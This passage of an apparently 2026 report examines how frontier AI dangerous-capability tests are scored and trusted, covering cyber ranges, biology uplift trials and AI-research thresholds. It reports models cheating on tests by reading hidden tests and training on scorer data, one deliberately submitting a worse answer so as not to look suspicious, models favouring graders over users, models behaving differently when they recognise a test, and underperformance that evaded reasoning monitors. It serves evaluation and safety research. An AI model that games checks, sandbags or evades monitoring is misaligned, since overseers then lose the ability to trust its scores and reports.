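Company policies also define their thresholds in other terms. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes Anthropic's threshold for automated research. A model reaches it when AI capabilities are advancing, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. A company could meet that definition by running thousands of agents with modest time horizons on the right tasks, or miss it despite having agents with very long horizons if a shortage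 of computing power held its research back. Measuring the speed of research is more direct, and METR attempted this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A horizon is more useful for deciding when to test and how urgently. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they more than triple in the six months that may pass between two of Anthropic's risk reports, so a developer with a comfortable margin in one report could have none by the next. A company could commit to running a full set of dangerous-capability tests whenever a new model's horizon has doubled since the last set. That rule would still work if all the horizon estimates were wrong by the same factor.

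A short horizon can also help rule out a danger if the dangerous task would take far longer than the horizon. GPT-4's horizon of under four minutes was good evidence that it could not carry out a week-long attack alone, even allowing for large errors in the human completion times. Today's horizons are too long to rule out most software tasks this way.

A developer that wants to use time horizons in a release decision has to measure them itself before the release, because METR publishes a horizon only once a model is public and does not promise to cover every important release. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it still had no published figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The developer also needs enough long tasks that its new model still fails some of them.

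## Checking whether a score can be trusted

A time horizon, like any other test score, is only meaningful if the agent tried to do the task it was given. An agent that cheats can pass without the skill the task was meant to measure, and an agent that sandbags can fail a task it could have passed. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can lead to either, and can also make an agent behave better in a test than it would in real use.

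### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task doesn't allow. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

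When a model cheats and nobody notices, the scoring program records a pass and the score goes up. If reviewers notice, they have to decide how to count the run. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that decision changed the time horizon more than twentyfold.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | When it would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | If the model would have failed all of them without cheating |
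| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | If it would have done as well on them as on similar runs |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | If it would have passed all of them without cheating |

Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20% if the cheating runs count as failures, 40% if the testers drop them and 70% if they count as successes. The testers want to know how often it would have succeeded if cheating had been impossible. If they caught all the cheating, the answer is between 20% and 70%, but they cannot narrow it down because the agent never finished the real task in those five runs.

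Counting cheating as failure tends to understate ability, since an agent that takes a shortcut may have been able to do the work without it. Counting it as success gives the agent credit for work it did not do. This matters most on the longest tasks, which largely determine how far the fitted curve extends. A horizon of 270 hours is about nine times as long as METR's longest task.

Dropping the runs is fair only if cheating has nothing to do with difficulty. If an agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, dropping those runs removes many of its likely failures and makes it look better than it is. Dropping them also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time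 work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which both suggested that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones. A rough calculation supports the point about the trend. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours in February, which would grow to about 23 hours by late June at METR's January doubling time of 131 days. That is within both intervals in the table and far below 270 hours.

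That reasoning is good enough for a threshold as distant as full automation, where the verdict would hold even if the estimated horizon were several times too low. It would be much weaker for a model close to a threshold, because relying on the trend assumes there has been no sudden jump, and tests are partly meant to detect such jumps. The other scores also came from OpenAI, and a model that cheats on METR's tasks may cheat on other tests too. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says it did not change any of its conclusions as a result.

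The best remedy for cheating is to close the loophole and run the task again, so that testers measure what the agent can do without cheating instead of guessing. Testers can also state the rules more clearly, since METR believes that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat. They should watch for more cheating when they raise the thinking effort to get a model's best performance. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a weak positive link between thinking effort and cheating, though its strength varied a lot between models.

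METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because the openness suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. Less than two weeks later, agents in a test that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover began the activity that led to the Hugging Face break-in. METR also warned that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported a finding that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good news if reviewers still catch as large a share of cheating as before.

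### How training can teach a model to please its grader

In reinforcement learning, the grader is whatever scores the model's attempts. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the developer's intentions scores the same as one that works out what the grader rewards and aims for that. If the grader has a flaw, the second model can score higher.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency by changing what models believed about their grader. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy read that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and that users preferred single ones, while the other read the reverse. If each copy then favours the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is putting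 the grader's preferences ahead of the users'. The researchers used training rather than a prompt because a model might disbelieve preferences stated in a prompt or suspect a test. To check the method, they trained three models to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had broken the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, which suggests it already acted as if finishing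 was what counted.

The quotation-mark experiment and two others on coding style showed a similar trend. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 sided with the grader more as training went on. Its preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed much less, so the growing influence was mostly the grader's. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues found that training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

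These results do not show how often the released o3 behaves this way, since it went through safety training that the tested versions lacked. The trend also varied between tasks, and the experiments covered only coding. But the results give a plausible reason why cheating would become more common as companies do more reinforcement learning, unless they also improve their graders. They also suggest a model may look for a grader in safety tests. In one transcript that the researchers selected, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

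### When a model recognises a test

How often models seem to recognise tests depends on how researchers check. One way is to count how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites two such measurements from 2025. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of certain runs. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

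Another way to check whether models can recognise a test is to ask them. Li and colleagues gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of the three big companies did better than its predecessors. The task may have been somewhat easier than it sounds, because the test transcripts were mostly short chats while more of the real ones were coding sessions. A model that can recognise a test when asked also doesn't necessarily do so unprompted while it works.

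Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found activity that distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six open models they studied, scoring above 70% on the same scale. Yet in every model, at least 93.9% of responses showed no sign of awareness, and a strong internal signal on a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

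A model's failure to mention being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. A speaker in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* asked how far testers can trust the other 80% of runs when a model mentions the test in 20%. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less than GPT-5.5 did, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, but OpenAI's system card cautions that the model may be recognising tests without saying so. Frequent mentions are also a problem. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

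Several experiments suggest that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers, then repeated the experiment with a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models. However, it may have worked partly as a hint to be careful, and a model that recognises a test by itself would not get that hint. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) avoided this problem by altering the internal activity of three open models to make them more or less aware of being tested. Their behaviour also changed.

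These experiments measured conduct, so they provide little evidence about scores for dangerous skills. Awareness of being tested could raise or lower those scores. If a model concludes that a company network is simulated, it may attack the network more freely than it would a real one, or it may hold back.

Adding realistic details may not be the best way to make tests harder for a model to recognise. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the model's awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, rather than how realistic the scenario was. It also found that this awareness disappeared when researchers removed instructions telling the model to reflect on its own thinking. Testers should therefore first ask whether anyone would give an agent this task. To test ordinary conduct, they can use real tasks instead of invented ones. Transformer reports that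 OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model and has the new model respond instead. This is less useful for testing dangerous skills, because few real conversations involve things like an attack on a power grid.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging lowers a score, and the result can look like an honest failure. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

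Hidden underperformance can also have less deliberate causes. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer who tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model may only suppress it. Training a model not to refuse may also stop its open refusals but leave it quietly doing poor work. Testers should therefore check for sandbagging even in models with their safeguards removed.

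Taylor and colleagues tested the available checks in a blind trial. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests, and another team had to identify those two. The second team spent up to 160 hours studying transcripts, trying prompts and using tools that read the models' internal activity. It missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones, so it judged only one model correctly. When it was also allowed to train the models, it judged two of the five correctly.

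The easiest check is to compare a score with related ones. METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes and judged this an on-trend improvement over GPT-5. A score well below what the model's other results predict would deserve a closer look, though it may only reflect uneven ability, as GPT-6 Astra's weak evasion score in Irregular's tests probably does. This check would miss a model that underperforms on all the related tests.

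Reading a model's reasoning can reveal a plan to underperform deliberately, but only if the model writes the plan down. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training runs of Claude Opus 4.8, including cases where the model never mentioned one. If a developer trains a model to make its reasoning look good, the model may learn to hide its intentions. METR praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol this way.

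Interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal activity, can detect intentions that the model doesn't write down. In the blind trial, one of these tools correctly flagged a sandbagging model on many tests, but it also flagged models that weren't sandbagging, and the team found the results hard to trust. Such a tool looks for patterns that researchers already associate with deception, so it could miss underperformance with a different pattern.

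Fine-tuning worked best. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task brought every sandbagging model up to its full performance. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. This matters much less for a threshold decision, because testers want the model's best performance regardless of what had been holding it back.

But fine-tuning has limits. Training on other tasks did not help, so testers need a correct solution to the type of task they are testing, and there may be none for a new kind of attack. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models trained to underperform may be easier to restore than one that sandbags without being trained to. The trial used versions of a single base model, and one team had trained them to fool the other, so it is better evidence about a dishonest developer than about sandbagging that arises by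 accident.

### A review procedure

A review based on METR's own process could have four steps:

1. Software flags suspicious runs. METR uses language models and keyword searches for this, and people also flag runs by hand. Useful warning signs include attempts to reach the scoring program, mentions of being tested, and failures on tasks much easier than ones the model has passed.
2. People read the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the rest. If they read 59 unflagged successes and find no cheating, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the unflagged successes involved cheating they would have recognised.
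3. Several reviewers agree on a new score for each affected run. Where they find a loophole, they fix the task and run it again. Where they suspect sandbagging, they fine-tune the model and repeat the test on tasks it has not seen.
4. The testers publish the result under each scoring rule, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also publish the number of cheating runs and how often the model mentioned being tested.

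If the results under every rule fall on the same side of the trigger score, the choice of rule does not affect whether the model has reached it. If the trigger were 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored below it under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. In that case, the testers would need to repair the tasks and repeat the runs before anyone relied on the score.

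## Testing for dangerous skills in cyber attack and in biology

Even after reviewers have removed the cheating, a score is only evidence about the task the testers built. In cybersecurity, that task can be close to a real attack. Testers can set up a company network on their own machines, give an agent a criminal's goal and let it attack from start to finish without hurting anyone. They can't test a model's ability to make a biological weapon this way, because making one could cause the disaster the test is meant to prevent. Instead, they test parts of the work separately, with harmless substitutes, and estimate how much the model would help with the whole. Developers therefore rely much more on inference when they rule on a biology threshold than on a cyber threshold, where they can point to break-ins that agents carried out in tests.

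### Puzzles, known flaws and real software

The easiest cyber tests to run are capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the agent must retrieve hidden data from a small, deliberately vulnerable system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each puzzle tests only one skill, and the format reveals to the agent that there is a planted weakness to find.

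Exploit benchmarks test whether an agent can attack a known flaw in real software. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on one of them, ExploitBench, but leaked answers may have helped, because the flaws were already public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement built from 20 serious flaws in a browser component, all disclosed between June and August 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this version. Leaked answers may explain only part of the drop, since the newer flaws could also be harder to exploit.

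During that test, Astra also found and used two previously undisclosed flaws. These are better evidence of skill than the 100% score, because a model can't memorise the solution to a problem nobody has published. Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the Hugging Face break-in, is harder to interpret because some of the benchmark's tasks are impossible.

A more demanding test gives the agent ordinary, current software and asks it to find a way in. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite has 226 such challenges on real software and devices, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system that would let an attacker run commands on the server. It found another in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off a layer of the browser's protection, so that flaw alone would not compromise a normal installation.

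Irregular sorted the challenges by expected difficulty, but the results do not match its predictions well. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any Elite challenges, but if the labels are this unreliable at the lower levels, we can infer little from that about how far the models are from solving one. Failure to find a flaw in real software is also ambiguous, because the tester may not know whether one exists.

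### Scoring an attack with many steps

Finding a flaw gets an attacker into one machine. To steal a company's data, the attacker usually has to get through several machines in turn and recover from mistakes. Cyber ranges test whether an agent can do all of this.

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company network, has 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. McFadyen and colleagues report that the steps form nine milestones for scoring.

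The average number of steps completed and the share of runs finished can give very different impressions of progress. If an agent has the same chance p of getting past each of 32 steps, and any failure ends the run, its chance of finishing is p^32. With p = 0.96, it finishes about 27% of runs and completes about 17 steps on average. With p = 0.98, it finishes 52% and averages about 23 steps. Halving the failure rate at each step almost doubles the number of successful attacks but raises the average number of steps by only a third. Real agents can retry a step, and some steps are much harder than others, but testers should still report both numbers.

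In AISI's April results, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It finished 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps per run. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos Preview's three complete runs, at 32 steps each, account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. Its other seven runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus's average, so most of its lead came from the three runs it finished.

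When a test is a chain of steps, failure at an early step can also hide the skill that testers want to measure. Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack the equipment. One remedy is to start some runs partway along the chain. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a stronger version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts in May.

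### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

These first two ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for agents. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some of them pointed to GPT-5.5, which did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to finish The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. These results are a fair objection to calling Mythos Preview unique, but they do not make its skills less dangerous. The tests' lack of defences was a better reason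 to doubt the danger.

The Decoder reported that by then the two models had saturated AISI's tests, meaning they scored too high for the tests to tell strong models apart. AISI had already said it needed harder ranges with real defences. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure.

| Range | What it simulates | First completed by | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
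| The Last Ones | A small company network with planted weaknesses | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 runs, then 6 of 10 with a newer version | None active |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial equipment behind an office network | The newer Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 runs | None active |
| Zero Energy | A hardened research company with no planted way in | GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 | Automated protection software, but nobody responding to alarms |

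Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its three separate parts, for office work, administration and research. AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The agents started with a connection to the network but no login, and AISI told them only to gain administrative control of the research part.

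GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168 in model usage. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that one run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

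GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is strong evidence that it can reliably attack this network. An agent with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times out of twelve only about 5% of the time (0.78^12), so the model's rate is probably higher than that. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve runs attacked the same one, and the model could have found the same weakness each time if the network happened to have one that suited it. AISI would learn more from one run on each of twelve different networks, but it can't easily build that many because each range takes five months.

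At $168 each, the 20,000 successful break-ins that the ransomware gangs in the earlier example needed would cost about $3.4 million. A real gang would pay more, because some of its targets would have people watching the network and it would first have to get past the model's safeguards.

### Missing defenders and a set-up error

Zero Energy's protection software could block some actions automatically, but no person or AI system investigated its warnings. In a large company, a security team might have noticed the intruder during those 15 hours and cut it off. Some evidence suggests that this would have helped. Astra succeeded on only about half of Irregular's evasion challenges. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduced an open set of ranges in June, found that the models of the time left warning signs when they faced defences and were far from reliable over a whole attack. The Zero Energy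 results make the finding about reliability out of date, at least for undefended networks, but Zero Energy did not test whether the newer models have also become stealthier.

A test without defenders is more realistic for the many companies that have no defensive team, or have one that goes home at night. An attack of median length that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would be over by 9:30 on Saturday morning.

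AISI also misconfigured the router, so the agents could reach protected internal systems directly. It had meant them to break into the outer machines first. The runs are therefore good evidence that the models can take over the inside of a hardened network, but much weaker evidence that they could have got in from outside. Repeating the runs with the correct setting would show how much the error helped the agents.

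Some other differences from a real network also made the attack easier. AISI turned off one Windows protection that did not work well on simulated machines, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. But Zero Energy also lacked the outdated equipment and the employees who make mistakes that real networks have, which made the attack harder. AISI also thinks a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. Nobody has measured these effects, so it isn't clear whether an average company would be easier or harder to attack than Zero Energy.

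### How the results bear on the Critical rating

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September, three months before AISI published its results. A model can qualify for that rating either by exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems or by carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets.

The evidence that OpenAI published in September was mostly about the first criterion. In addition to running benchmarks, OpenAI had security experts direct Astra in attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, the model found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control. OpenAI had to extrapolate from these two systems to the "many" in the criterion, though Irregular's separate discoveries in a database, a browser and a phone made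 the extrapolation easier to justify.

Zero Energy is evidence about the second way to meet the Critical threshold. The agents had only a goal, and AISI watched them form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. That fits "novel" well. "Hardened" is more debatable, because of the router error and because nobody was responding to alarms. AISI says the results support OpenAI's view that both models are Critical, which is reasonable because a model can meet the threshold in either way. If the rating depended on Zero Energy alone, AISI should first repeat the test with the router fixed and a security team on duty.

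AISI's support is also useful because AISI has no product to sell. It still depended on OpenAI for versions without cyber safeguards, and it had from 10 to 13 November to test the pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had already accepted the Critical rating, so AISI's result mainly confirmed it. A company that wanted to avoid that rating would find an outside result like this hard to dismiss.

### Testing parts of the work in biology

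Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns people with a basic technical background. Such a person would have to find the right information, turn it into a plan, get materials and equipment, do the physical work and notice when something had gone wrong. A model could help with some of these stages but not others. Evaluators combine several kinds of test because no single safe test covers every stage.

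Agentic tasks cover the work that happens on a computer. An agent might get a scientific database, some analysis software and a design problem about a harmless organism, and a program or a specialist grades its answer. These tasks are fairly cheap to repeat with every new model. They make good rule-out tests, which are so much easier than the threshold that failing one shows the model has not reached it. An agent that cannot solve a routine design problem is unlikely to replace a world-leading specialist. Passing is less informative, because a design that a program grades as correct may not work in a laboratory.

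In expert red teaming, specialists question the model at length, as an attacker might, and judge whether its advice would work. They can follow up on surprising answers and recognise small errors that would ruin an attempt, which isn't possible with a fixed list of questions. But unlike these experts, a novice may not know what to ask and may follow bad advice that an expert would ignore.

An uplift trial directly measures a model's effect on people by randomly assigning participants to work with or without it, then comparing how well they do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, note that most earlier public trials compared written plans or searches for information, and that the few involving laboratory work were short or had no more than ten participants. Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so it makes sense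 to reserve them for models that have passed the agentic tasks and worried the experts.

Anthropic used all three kinds of evidence for Mythos Preview. In April, it concluded in the system card that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, citing weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and deciding which hypotheses deserve attention. An automated test of facts would miss most of these weaknesses, so the conclusion relies heavily on specialists' judgement of the model's work. Anthropic applied the threshold's February wording, which it replaced in May, so later conclusions are not strictly comparable with this one.

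There is less public evidence about chemical weapons. Developers usually assess them together with biological weapons, but a chemist faces different obstacles, so a trial in biology is a poor substitute for one in chemistry.

### The trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modeled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but none involved a dangerous virus.

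All participants could use search engines and videos. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference too small to show that the models helped or hindered.

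The models seem to have helped with smaller parts of the work. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 6% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with models. When they later pooled the results, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

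So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. By the standard formula for a one-sided test like theirs, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. Their result is good evidence against a large effect like the one they had planned for, but they could also have got it if the model had doubled a novice's chance of success.

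The trial also left out parts of the real problem: finding materials, setting up a laboratory, and joining the separate tasks into one project. Both groups would probably have done worse on the full problem, though a model might have helped more with the planning than it did with the laboratory work.

### What the mid-2025 models can still tell us

The newest models in the trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants could use only in its last weeks. Both are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. A developer could not cite this trial to show that a model released in late 2026 is safe.

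The result for the group without models remains more useful. With eight weeks, a stocked laboratory and internet access, about one novice in fifteen completed the central tasks. This gives evaluators a baseline for judging how much a newer model would have to add. It also shows that a lack of written instructions was not the only obstacle, since participants could find plenty online.

The trial also gives reason to be cautious about other kinds of evidence. By mid-2025, models were beating experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting, but these scores did not translate into success in the laboratory. Specialists and experienced forecasters did not predict the results much better. They expected models to more than double the success rate, from 12% of people without a model to 27% with one, and both figures were too high. Expert red teaming depends on much the same kind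 of judgement about what a novice could do with a model's advice, so developers should be wary of treating it as a measurement of uplift.

The problems in the trial suggest where newer models might make more difference. On one task, the models often gave incorrect designs and recommended the wrong supplies. Hong and colleagues note that specialised AI systems released since the trial make far fewer such errors, and an agent that can run the relevant software can check its own design. Other difficulties were physical. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some skills are easier to copy from a video than to learn from text. Better reasoning alone will not remove that obstacle, but a model that watches someone work and corrects them might.

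Four in ten participants never uploaded a picture of their work, which is one of the easier ways to get help with a practical problem. But using a model more did not predict success at growing cells, so more practice at prompting might not have helped much. A new trial could test this by giving one group much more training with current agents. It could also count intermediate steps from the start, since these showed differences that did not appear in the final success rates.

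### The latest rulings on biology

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold, which covers known weapons. This does not contradict the trial, because Opus 5.5 is much more capable than the models the novices used. Anthropic also has to change little when it assumes that a new model has crossed this threshold, because the corresponding protections have been in place since May 2025.

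The higher threshold, for novel weapons, is harder to assess. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests like these would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. His doubt is well founded, because there are too few world-leading specialists to fill an uplift trial. The judgment therefore depends on computer tasks and expert opinion, and neither can confirm that a new weapon would work.

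Sandbagging is also more likely to undermine a finding that a model lacks a skill than a finding that it has one. GPT-6.2 Astra showed that it could take over Zero Energy by doing so, but a low score on a biological design task could reflect either a lack of skill or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests that pushed Astra to evade the software monitoring its reasoning, it could underperform without being caught. This result covers one company's model acting under instruction and does not suggest that Mythos 5.2 did anything similar. Still, a developer relying on low biology scores should also run the fine-tuning check for sandbagging, using harmless tasks of the same kind.

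## Testing whether AI is speeding up AI research

The pace of AI research depends on a whole company, including its agents, the staff who direct them and the computers they share. A sandboxed test such as a cyber range, which tests one model at a time, can't reproduce all of that. The best evidence on automated research therefore comes from company records, and the companies control who can see them.

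The danger is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which speeds up development further. Anthropic wants its threshold to trigger early in such a loop, before progress becomes extremely fast.

### Anthropic's two routes

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's threshold can be reached in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" two years of progress, at the baseline rate, within a single year.

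Anthropic sets the baseline by considering both the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to research and the fastest extended progress it has seen without substantial AI help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so hiring or a new data centre alone would not be enough. The trend must also seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

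Before version 3.0, a model reached the policy's lower research threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Anthropic looked for that ability with a set of research tasks, which a tester can run on a new model in days. The doubling test measures the company's pace of progress, so testers can't run it on a model. But the new wording covers a case that the old one missed, in which many narrow agents speed up research even though none of them could replace a junior employee.

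### Research tasks and their saturation

Anthropic used its research tasks as a rule-out test, on the reasoning that a model that failed them was unlikely to speed up real research much. It set target scores and estimated how long a skilled person would need to reach them. In April 2026 it published these results:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Target and equivalent human time |
|---|---|---|---|
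| Speed up a low-level program (a kernel) | 190 times faster | 399 times faster | 300 times: 40 hours |
| Forecast a time series (lower error is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | Below 5.3: 40 hours |
| Speed up language-model training | 34 times faster | 52 times faster | 4 times: 4 to 8 hours |
| Train a four-legged robot | 20.96 | 30.87 | 12: 4 hours |
| Write a new compiler | 65.8% of hard tests | 77.2% of hard tests | 90%: 40 hours |

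Mythos Preview missed only the compiler target. Anthropic concluded that the suite could no longer show that a model was below the threshold, and it left these results out of its decision. The scores also depended heavily on the set-up. With an experimental harness, Opus 4.6 made the kernel 427 times faster, a larger speedup than Mythos Preview achieved with the standard harness.

Mythos Preview also cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen on these tasks before. It moved computation out of the timed part of a program, and it trained a forecasting model on the scorer's test data. Anthropic excluded those runs.

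Harder tasks would help for a while, though Kinniment and colleagues found in November that research-related abilities were becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's own tasks were saturated, so in April it relied on its experience of using Mythos Preview. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, judged that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic reported that in one session a user caught four errors in a technical tutorial the model had written, and that errors remained even after the user asked it to check its facts. The model also announced that a training run was complete because it had mistaken the target for the progress so far.

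These examples show much more about whether the model could replace researchers than about whether it could speed them up. Someone who has to catch the model's errors may still finish sooner than they would alone. Anthropic considered this possibility but thought it unlikely, because it expected dramatic acceleration to require either a model that could fill many senior roles or extreme specialised skills that its staff would easily notice. By November, that looked like a poor assumption.

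### What staff report and how much code they write

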